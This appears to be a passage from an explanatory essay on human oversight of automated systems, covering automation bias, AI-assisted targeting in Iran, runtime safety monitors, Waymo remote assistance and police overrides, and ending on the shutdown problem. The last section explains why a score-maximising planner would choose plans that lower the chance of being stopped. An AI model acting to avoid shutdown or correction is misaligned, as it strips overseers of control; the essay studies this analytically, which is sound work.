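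The same study looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Some human involvement was apparent for 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People seem to supervise least closely where mistakes would be hardest to spot. These percentages are rough because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic often could not see whether somebody checked the work later.

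### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people do a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. People without the aid did better at monitoring than those with it, who missed events that the aid failed to flag. People with the aid also followed its wrong advice when it contradicted their training and instruments that were always accurate.

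The coding testers fit this description well, because the danger was visible in plain text and they caught less of it as the number of requests grew. The currency plan is a less clear case, since someone who had forgotten that each step allows only one action could study the plan closely and still approve it. The reason for a miss matters because fewer and better-timed requests might help a tired reviewer but would not help one who lacks the information.

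Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias, and can disregard, override or stop the system. The Act as passed in 2024 applied this requirement to most such systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest for most of them and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

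Awareness is a weak requirement. The testers in Anthropic's experiment knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and six in seven still approved the dangerous command. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. This doesn't help if both rely on the same poor photograph. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

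### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a US military program built on Palantir software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes in satellite and drone images. A user selects a target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. Analysts are responsible for checking the computer's labels, so a person has to act at several points before a strike.

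It is unclear how much those people can check. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, cites the US commander's statement that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. It argues that analysts still have to know when to question a recommendation. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, says that operators' time for reviewing the intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. CSIS, by contrast, argues that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour. Its main evidence is an exercise in which about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. That comparison measures output per person and does not show how many targets were wrong.

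A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 20 reviewers who split them up and worked around the clock would have had about 29 minutes for each. Staff had also examined many targets long before the war. The actual review time per target depends on how many people did the checking and how much they had done in advance, and the US military has released neither.

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, by O'Connor's count. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the military normally reviews such targets. The school was inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, which was probably on a list that the military had compiled over decades and that its lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before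 a strike. If something seems odd, they can use software to compare satellite images taken at different times.

Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in public business listings. But a reviewer who had only the old information and didn't compare images would have had little reason to doubt that the whole site was military. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone asked for the comparison. They blamed the people who gathered the intelligence and said AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

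Later reporting attributes a larger role to AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. The officials listed flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The accounts differ on the role of AI but agree that the information was old. In the terms used for the delivery robot, the state estimate was wrong, and a reviewer could not have corrected it by checking the same estimate again, even with more time. The rover engineers, by contrast, caught the sand ripples because they had a different set of pictures.

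Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He added that this kind of use didn't violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. Albergotti reported in March that Palantir had given no sign of wanting to remove people entirely from choosing and striking targets, although it expected language models to play a larger part in future. In November, Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described the company's focus on protecting civilians.

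A human probably does make the final decision, but that leaves most of the important questions open. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The public does not know how long anyone looked at the Minab target before the strike, which images they had, whether Maven had recommended the target or only displayed it, or whether a reviewer could have delayed the attack to ask for more information. The answers would show whether the approval more closely resembled the rover engineers' or the coding testers'.

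Some of these answers may not exist. The monitoring group Airwars reports in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) that a US military spokesperson told it in March that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular airstrikes. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether anyone checks the results matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. Anthropic could measure its testers because it had a record of every command and click. Without a similar record of which strikes relied on AI and what reviewers saw, nobody can work out how often reviewers catch a wrong target.

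## Limits enforced while a plan runs

Anthropic's automatic checker let some dangerous commands through, but a program can enforce certain limits more reliably. For example, a runtime monitor can use a robot's speed, brakes and distance from a wall to calculate whether the robot can still stop before reaching it. Engineers can prove that the monitor will always brake in time if its figures are right.

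### Checking one action at a time

The engineers who approved the Mars drives had to predict where the rover would be after hundreds of metres. Monitoring is easier, because the monitor only has to check whether the next action leaves the machine a safe way out. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the monitor as a filter between the planner and the motors that passes safe commands unchanged and alters or replaces the rest.

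The filter works the same way regardless of how the planner chose a command or whether the command serves the goal. The proof therefore gets no harder as the planner becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they retrain the planner. The Robotarium, a laboratory that lets outsiders run their own code on its small robots over the internet, uses such a filter because its staff could not check every visitor's program. The filter prevents the robots from colliding whatever the program commands.

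Hobbs and colleagues don't regard a filter as a substitute for a reasonably good planner. A filter costs money and adds parts that can fail or be attacked, so they advise against using one where a simple, fully tested controller could do the whole job.

### When a robot has to brake

Suppose a robot is driving toward an obstacle at v = 10 m/s. It can brake at a = 5 m/s², but its brakes take τ = 0.5 s to respond. To stop, it needs

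vτ + v²/(2a) = 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 5 + 10 = 15 m

The monitor therefore has to act before the obstacle is 15 m away. If it waits until 12 m, the robot will hit the obstacle at about 5.5 m/s. At 12 m the robot hasn't yet broken the rule against collisions, but it can no longer avoid breaking it. Hobbs and colleagues call a state safe only if the machine can keep obeying the rule from there.

Now suppose the lidar's distance readings can be wrong by up to 3 m. A reading of 15 m could mean a true distance of 12 m, so the monitor has to brake at a reading of 18 m. If that reading is 3 m too low, the obstacle is 21 m away and the robot stops 6 m sooner than necessary. The robot could instead drive more slowly. At 8.7 m/s it needs just under 12 m to stop, so the monitor could keep braking at a reading of 15 m.

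### Handing control to a simpler program

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, pairs an advanced controller that nobody has fully verified with a simple one that engineers have. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that such arrangements matter more as controllers come to rely on machine learning. In the braking example, the simple controller does nothing but brake. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

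1. The planner proposes a command, such as continuing at 10 m/s.
2. The monitor predicts where the robot would be at the next check.
3. It calculates whether the robot could still stop from there.
4. If so, the command goes through. If not, the simple controller brakes at once.

With accurate sensors and the obstacle 16.2 m away, one more step would bring the robot to 15.2 m, so the monitor allows the command. The next step would bring it to 14.2 m, so the monitor brakes instead, and the robot stops 20 cm short of the obstacle. The monitor allows only commands that leave the robot able to brake in time, and the robot remains able to do so while braking. A robot that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one.

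For a robot braking in a straight line, a formula gives all the safe states. For more complicated machines, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check where it ends. Simulation handles changing surroundings better than a formula does, but small errors grow over a long simulation. It also lets designers use a backup planner they don't fully trust, because the monitor checks each escape path the planner proposes. If the planner fails to find a new path, the machine follows the last one that passed.

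Designers also have to decide when the planner gets control back. If it regains control as soon as the robot is safe, it may speed up and trigger the brakes again, making the robot jerk along. Some monitors keep control until the robot has finished a manoeuvre or a person has assessed the problem.

### Removing unsafe actions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) developed a shield to keep programs that learn by trial and error from breaking a safety rule. Engineers supply the rule in temporal logic, along with a rough model of how the world might respond to each action. Before the program runs, an algorithm treats the task as a game against the world and finds every state from which the program can obey the rule whatever the world does. While the program runs, the shield blocks any action that might take it out of those states.

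One of their examples is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. Opening the valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must then stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. That can add 6 litres if nobody draws any water. Opening the valve at 94 litres could therefore bring the tank to 100, so the shield keeps the valve shut at any level above 93, even though the rule doesn't mention that number.

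A shield can give the learning program a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the program's choice when that choice is unsafe. Replacement also works with a finished planner, without retraining it. But a program that trains with its unsafe choices replaced may never learn to avoid them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield always leaves at least one action available, and that it blocks an action only if a violation could follow in their model of the world. Both results depend on the model. If water came in at 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could make the tank overflow.

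On a slippery floor, there may be no action that is certain to be safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses the probability of disaster and lets the user set a threshold for it. It tests its shields in small grid worlds, including one with lava beside a slippery path and one where an opponent tries to catch the learner. The program computes each shield once, before training. In the world with the opponent, it assumes that the opponent plays as well as possible, so the learner doesn't have to discover how to escape by trial and error.

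### Keeping a margin above zero

A control barrier function is a number h(x) that measures how much safety margin a machine has in state x. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at the edge. For the robot, ignoring the delay in the brakes, the margin is the distance d to the obstacle minus the braking distance:

h = d − v²/10

The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin h changes, and α is a function that is zero when h is zero and grows with h. A large margin can shrink quickly, but the permitted rate falls as the margin narrows. At h = 0 the margin cannot shrink at all, so if the robot starts with h above zero, h never falls below zero.

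Let α(h) be h per second, and let u be the robot's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. At 10 m/s, dh/dt is −10 − 2u, so the condition becomes u ≤ (h − 10)/2. The filter then requires the following of a robot travelling at that speed:

| Distance to the obstacle | Margin h | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m | Not speed up |
| 15 m | 5 m | Brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
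| 10 m | 0 m | Brake at the full 5 m/s² |

Among the commands that meet the condition, the filter selects the one closest to the one the planner issued. The robot therefore slows down early and gently, whereas in a Simplex arrangement it would stay at full speed and then brake hard. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes uses in car safety systems and in a robot walking across stepping stones.

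The designer must make sure that the machine can always meet the condition. The robot can do so whenever h is zero or more, because full braking satisfies the condition. If the designer chose h = d, which ignores speed, the condition would not include acceleration, so the filter could not make the robot brake.

Hobbs and colleagues recommend these filters as a way to avoid abrupt switching, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists rapid switching, or "chattering", among their problems. It also prefers Simplex for machines with limited hardware, because choosing the closest safe command takes processing time. The paper proposes its own Simplex design, which may bias the comparison, but the processing time is a real drawback for a small robot.

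### Pulling up an F-16

Between 1992 and 2004, US Air Force F-16s flew into the ground in 34 accidents that killed 24 people, according to Fabara (2012). A hard turn can make a fighter pilot black out, and a busy or disoriented pilot may not notice the ground approaching. In 2014 the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Auto GCAS is a Simplex arrangement with a human pilot in place of the planner. It keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up now and compares this with a stored map of the terrain. At the last moment when pulling up would still prevent a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

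In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took control and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The individual saves are strong evidence that the system works, since an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up. AFRL also says the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions, but the saves alone can't confirm that figure because neither organisation reports how many F-16s have hit the ground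 with Auto GCAS on board.

The designers of the collision-avoidance system ranked its requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find out what counted as unnecessary, researchers had pilots fly toward the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained, because an alert pilot would have pulled up by then.

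Pilots can turn the system off, or choose a setting with smaller safety buffers for low flying. According to NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, a test team initially let pilots override the system at any time, even during a recovery, but an override of just 0.3 seconds could lose the aircraft hundreds of feet of altitude. The team then locked out the pilot's roll and yaw controls during a recovery, while still letting the pilot pull up harder. A pilot can cancel the manoeuvre by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the control stick or by pushing with 19 pounds of force. This keeps deliberate overrides easy while making it less likely that a confused pilot will override the system by accident.

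### Monitors for robots that plan with language models

Auto GCAS enforces one rule that engineers spent decades refining, but a robot in a chemistry laboratory may have to obey a whole manual. *LabGuard* (2026) describes a system that translates each laboratory rule from English into a specification with a fixed format, then compiles the specification into a monitor, a program that can intervene in the robot's controller during a task. Someone can inspect the specification before the robot moves, which is easier than inspecting the network that controls the robot.

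The written rules affected how the robot behaved in a simulated laboratory, but the method covers only rules that fit the format. *LabGuard* warns that the tests do not establish safety in a real laboratory, where sensors are noisy and calibration drifts.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) tested, on a real robot, a guard that makes a language model's plans follow rules written in temporal logic. The tests included attempts to trick the model into making harmful plans. Another language model helps produce the rules. The designers shield it from the instructions that reach the planner, because an attacker who could rewrite the rules wouldn't need to get past the guard.

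*ProbGuard* (2025) learns from records of past runs how an agent tends to move from one kind of situation to another, then estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe. It raises an alert when the estimate falls below a threshold, which can happen well before the agent breaks a rule. The estimate depends on those records, so a high probability may be unreliable when the agent is in a situation that rarely came up before.

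### Where the guarantees stop

A monitor that prevented every collision would still let the delivery robot drive through the tulips, because a flowerbed is not an obstacle. The park would have to give the keep-out zone to the monitor as well as to the planner. Designers look for missing rules by analysing the specification with formal tools and by recording every intervention, as Auto GCAS does. Rules that are too strict are easier to find in these records than missing rules, because a missing rule never triggers an intervention.

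A monitor also fails when its inputs fail. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an F-16 that lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after taking off in South Korea. Within the next 30 seconds, its navigation system and Auto GCAS both failed. Designers therefore have monitors check that each component is still sending signals and that the values are plausible. If a system it relies on has failed, Auto GCAS is supposed to do nothing, because a false reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. This is sensible, but it leaves pilots without protection when their instruments are least reliable.

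The monitor's model of the machine can be wrong too. If wet leaves reduce the robot's braking to 2.5 m/s², it needs 5 + 20 = 25 m to stop. Designers can have the monitor assume the worst braking they expect, but then the robot stops 10 m too early on a dry path. If that happens often, its owners may be tempted to switch the monitor off, as the F-16 pilots were.

Braking is a good backup only where it is safe to stand still. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so some monitors make sure it can always reach a circle where it can safely keep flying. A delivery robot shouldn't stop on a railway crossing. If the designers exclude the tracks from the safe stopping places, the monitor will hold the robot back until it has room to cross completely. Moving is not always safer, though, as the Cruise robotaxi's attempt to pull out of traffic showed. Auto GCAS has a list of situations in which it must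 not take over, including landing and aerial refuelling.

Two rules can also conflict so that no action is permitted. For example, an aircraft about to hit the ground may be able to climb only by entering forbidden airspace. With a separate monitor for each rule, the system can deal with the more urgent danger first and let the aircraft cross the boundary. A single monitor that checks both rules might turn the aircraft earlier and obey both, but Hobbs and colleagues report that combining monitors in this way takes much more time and money. With a shield, the program can detect such a conflict before the machine runs, by finding that the starting state is not in the safe set. With a barrier filter, the conflict may appear only while the machine is running, when no command meets every condition, so the filter needs a backup controller. The designers must decide in advance which rule the backup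 may break, much as they would when ranking the rules in a rulebook.

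## Changing the plan of a vehicle on the road

Designers can rank an aircraft's few safety rules in advance, but a robotaxi will eventually meet a situation that no rule covers, such as an unexpected arrangement of traffic cones. Braking keeps the car from hitting anything but may leave it blocking the street, so robotaxi companies keep people on call to help. Police officers, firefighters and regulators also need to change what the cars do, and they often can't wait for a car to signal for help.

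### How a robotaxi asks for help

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers a vehicle's questions or suggests a path but does not steer. At Waymo, the car usually starts the exchange. According to Waymo's *Fleet response*, if the car reaches a construction site where the cones could be closing either of two lanes, it may send a question to an agent. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed.

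The agent may tell the car which lane the cones close. This corrects the state estimate, and the planner then works out a new path. The agent can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path. In one of Waymo's examples, a car on a blocked, narrow street has to make way for a truck. Its planner normally keeps off private driveways, but an agent can suggest using one to make more room.

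The car keeps planning while it waits, and the problem may clear up before the agent replies. The car can also reject the agent's advice, or stop if its planner finds that safer. This reverses the roles at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine proposes a plan and the person approves it. If the car cannot continue, Waymo sends somebody to drive it away.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for every 43 cars, which can work because agents respond to requests and don't watch the other cars. The fleet was providing over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each agent on duty. If every ride led to one request, an agent would have less than two minutes for each. The load is probably much lighter on a normal day, because Waymo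 says the cars resolve the vast majority of situations that could lead to a request on their own.

The median one-way connection delay is about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. If the reply takes as long to arrive as the picture, an exchange with an agent abroad adds half a second, in which a car at 30 mph travels almost 7 metres. That delay would make it risky to steer a car remotely round a cyclist, but it matters little when the car is waiting at a row of cones. The agent will usually need longer than that to understand the scene.

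### Whether advice amounts to driving

Waymo maintains that its agents do not drive. It told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that they provide guidance and that the vehicle is always in charge of the "dynamic driving task", the industry's term for steering, braking, watching the road and deciding how to respond. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman replies that being in charge of a task is not the same as performing all of it. He argues that an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, and notes that a reported Waymo mishap involved this. Waymo also described the agent's information as "just one additional input". Koopman points out that a person pressing an accelerator pedal is still a driver, even though the pedal has been just one input to a computer for decades.

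He suggests that a Waymo car drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds when it requests help, then returns to Level 4. The engineering body SAE defines these levels of driving automation. At Level 2 a person has to supervise the whole time, and at Level 4 the system does all the driving within set limits. The comparison is imperfect because a Level 2 driver can grab the wheel, while Waymo's agents only answer questions or make suggestions.

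The two sides mostly agree on what the agents do but disagree about whether to call it driving. This matters because a driver needs a valid licence and may be liable for a mistake. Waymo's post answers some of Koopman's questions about qualifications. According to the post, all agents hold driving licences, the company checks their driving history, and only a team based in the United States handles the aftermath of collisions or coordinates with emergency services. The post doesn't address who is responsible when an agent's wrong answer leads to a crash.

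The car's ability to reject advice is a useful safeguard, but it works better for some kinds of advice than others. If an agent proposes a path through a parked van, the lidar will detect the van and the planner can refuse. But if the car requests help because its cameras can't make out a traffic light, and the agent wrongly reports that the light is green, the car may have no evidence to contradict the answer. Koopman concludes that the label matters less than whether the car and its assistant are safe enough together.

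### The same question from hundreds of cars

A power failure in nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some first ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for the answer. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reports that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the requests began to far exceed their usual number, and some cars sat at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

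Having enough agents for an average day does not help much when all the cars run into the same problem. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds to answer a request. If ten cars ask at once, they all have an answer in 30 seconds. If 300 cars ask at once, the agents need five rounds to get through them, and the last cars wait two and a half minutes. By then, those cars may be blocking junctions and causing other cars to ask for help. (Waymo has released neither the number of agents on duty that evening nor the time they took per request.)

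Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppages, almost two per vehicle. The commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the vehicle driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the vehicle. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary traffic, and that it's not always clear whether the vehicle needed the help it received.

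The commission had also asked how long the stoppages lasted. Waymo gave only the 120-second threshold and said that response times were "longer than typical". A car that blocked a junction for two minutes therefore counts the same as one that blocked it for an hour. Waymo also said that it couldn't speculate about the experience of emergency services, but that it knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved a car themselves.

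Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, so that the cars there treat dark lights as part of the outage and send fewer requests. This is better than hiring more agents, because one person's map entry can replace hundreds of separate answers. But the cars will then cross more dark junctions without a human check, and the filing doesn't cover how safely they do so.

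### An ambulance in Austin

In March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi was picking up a passenger near the scene of a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. It began a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* uses a bystander's video to reconstruct what followed. A woman pleaded with the car to go, but it didn't move. About 30 seconds into the video, a police officer arrived and scanned a QR code on the car to contact Waymo. He took about another 30 seconds to get into the front seat, then nearly a minute to disengage the automated system with Waymo's help and drive the car into a nearby garage. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes.

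The ambulance had already looked for another route, and the police said the delay had no serious consequences. The officer followed the procedure in Waymo's training guide, so an officer who had never seen the guide might have taken longer. Faster communication with the agents would have saved very little time, because most of the delay was spent getting an officer to the car, getting him inside and handing him control. A human driver could have reacted to the siren or the people shouting.

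Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports called blocking an ambulance "an unacceptable operational failure" and said that robotaxis that cannot handle sirens in a crisis should come off the road. One incident can't establish how often this happens, but it shows a gap in a service built around requests from the car. The people who most needed the car to move were standing next to it and could not simply tell it to.

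### Freeways in November 2026

A car won't request help with a problem it doesn't detect. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps in Phoenix and into construction zones on six occasions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes such events to the system giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards (a wrong trade-off), failing to recognise the construction zone (a wrong state estimate), or both.

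Waymo updated the software in June to address both faults and to slow the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone. The company also gave remote assistants more ability to help a car that has entered a construction zone. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

The problem returned on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another car came up behind California Highway Patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in a traffic break, patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all lanes so that nobody can pass. This clears a stretch of road ahead, where crews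 can remove debris or deal with an accident.

The Waymo car tried to pass. When an officer swerved in front of it, it tried to go round him, according to Barmann's (2026) description of the video in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*. It also drove briefly on the shoulder before the police blocked that too (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, bringing the number of such incidents since the start of October to eleven. Waymo said none of them caused a collision or an injury.

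On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. Its main reason was that the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, despite the corrections Waymo had made after May. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the traffic break also contributed (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo said it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company continued to test on freeways with trained people behind the wheel.

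On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on the remedy. The second concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software for this fault on 6 November, the day of the traffic break.

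Waymo says that, by its own figures, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the DMV's objection, because crash statistics don't count a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anybody, even if the crew working there was relying on the road being closed.

### An order that the car has to recognise

An officer's raised hand is an override, like the paddle switch that cancels an F-16's automatic recovery. The switch signals the system directly, but a raised hand reaches the planner only as part of a camera image. The software has to find the officer, recognise the gesture, and work out whether it is meant for this car and whether the person has the authority to give the order. The planner then has to rank obeying the order above obeying the traffic light but below not hitting anyone. If any of these steps fails, the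 car may continue with its original plan.

The public accounts of the traffic break don't establish what went wrong on I-280. The software may not have recognised the patrol cars as police, or it may have recognised them but treated the one that swerved as a hazard to get past. The second error would resemble the mistaken priorities behind the earlier recall. A monitor that checked only for collisions would not have intervened. The June update improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles only when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone, but a traffic break can happen anywhere on a freeway.

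An order also has to outlast the gesture. The defect in the November recall was that cars stopped for an officer's signal but might not stay stopped. In temporal logic, a designer might write the rule as

G(officer signals stop ⟹ stopped)

This requires the car to be stationary at every moment when it detects the signal. If a van passes between the car and the officer, the car no longer detects the signal, and the formula lets it go. A better version is

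G(officer signals stop ⟹ (stopped **U** officer waves the car on))

The car now has to wait for the wave, even when it cannot see the officer. But if the officer walks away without waving, the car will wait for ever, so it needs another way to end the wait, such as asking a remote agent. The Waymo fault may have had a different cause, since a perception program that stops tracking people as soon as they are hidden could produce the same behaviour under either formula.

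Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software, but Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after the company said it had deployed the update. In November 2026, NHTSA began to investigate whether the update had failed.

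Authority is harder to judge than a gesture, because anyone can put on a reflective jacket and wave. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if somebody who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. One answer is to demand more evidence for some orders than for others. Suppose that wrongly entering a junction is 50 times as bad as wrongly waiting, and let p be the probability that the person has authority. If the person waves the car through a red light, going is the better choice only when

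50(1 − p) < p

which means that p must be above 50/51, or about 98%. If the person signals the car to stop at a green light, the costs are the other way round, and stopping is better as long as p is above 1/51, or about 2%. The car should therefore stop for almost anyone but run a red light only for somebody who is almost certainly an officer. This is cautious, but it lets any prankster with a jacket hold up a robotaxi. It also treats waiting as nearly harmless, which it wasn't for the ambulance in Austin.

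### Orders to a whole fleet

California has given officials ways to reach driverless cars without relying on the cars' cameras. Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, requires companies to keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials and to equip each driverless car with a two-way voice link, so that an official beside the car can talk to a remote human operator. These requirements took effect on 1 July 2026. An officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue the company a notice of noncompliance, which the company must report to the DMV.

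The law also lets emergency officials send a company an "emergency geofencing message", which identifies an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to do so. The company can check who sent the message, and the planner can receive the order as a keep-out zone on its map, so the car doesn't have to interpret a gesture or decide whether the person making it is an officer.

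This suits a large fire or a shooting scene that officers expect to occupy for hours, but it is less useful once a car is already in the way. A car stuck halfway through a U-turn, as happened in Austin (where the California law doesn't apply), needs a path out as well as an order to leave. The voice link would let an officer explain the problem to someone immediately, but that person can move the car only as far as the company's system allows. Waymo's remote assistants ordinarily give advice that the car can reject.

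The DMV's freeway ban is a much broader order of the same kind. It works whether or not a car can recognise a construction zone, because the planner can leave freeways out of every route. It also rules out every freeway trip that would have gone well, and it will last until Waymo convinces the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Orders from different officials can also conflict. For example, an officer clearing an accident might wave all the traffic up a freeway ramp, where the DMV doesn't allow the car to go.

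These channels all work poorly for a traffic break. The closed stretch of road moves with the patrol cars, and the break may end before an official could mark it on a map and a company could pass it on. The officers on I-280 could influence the Waymo car only by driving in front of it.

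## Whether a planner has reason to accept an override

The Waymo car on I-280 may not have recognised the patrol officers' order. But a planner that recognises an order can still have a reason not to follow it, if it gives a higher score to a plan in which nobody interrupts.

### When a stop lowers the score

Suppose the delivery robot scores 10 for delivering a parcel and 0 if the park keeper stops it. Its planner predicts a 30% chance of a stop on the usual route, for an expected score of 7. Another plan scores only 9 for a delivery but lowers the chance of a stop to 10%, for an expected score of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. A planner that maximises its expected score picks the second plan. It needs no survival instinct to do so, because a stop prevents the delivery. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes its co-author Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if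 you're dead".

The argument that a planner has reason to resist an override assumes that its model includes the keeper and predicts when the keeper will step in, that some of its actions change the chance of this, and that its score counts a stop as a loss. An ordinary route planner doesn't meet the first condition, because its map has cells and costs but no keeper. Its stop button cuts the power to the motors, and an A* search doesn't consider whether anyone will press it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, agree that simple programs are straightforward to shut down with a button. They expect trouble only from systems general enough to consider influencing the button or the people near it.

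Whether a planner has reason to accept an override also depends on the rest of its goal, which may include respect for people's wishes, as Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In the park, a penalty of more than 1.1 for avoiding the keeper would make the usual route the better plan again. Soares and colleagues distrust such penalties because the planner would still gain from any form of avoidance that the penalty's wording didn't cover. They would rather build a planner that has nothing to gain from avoidance.

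### The off-switch game

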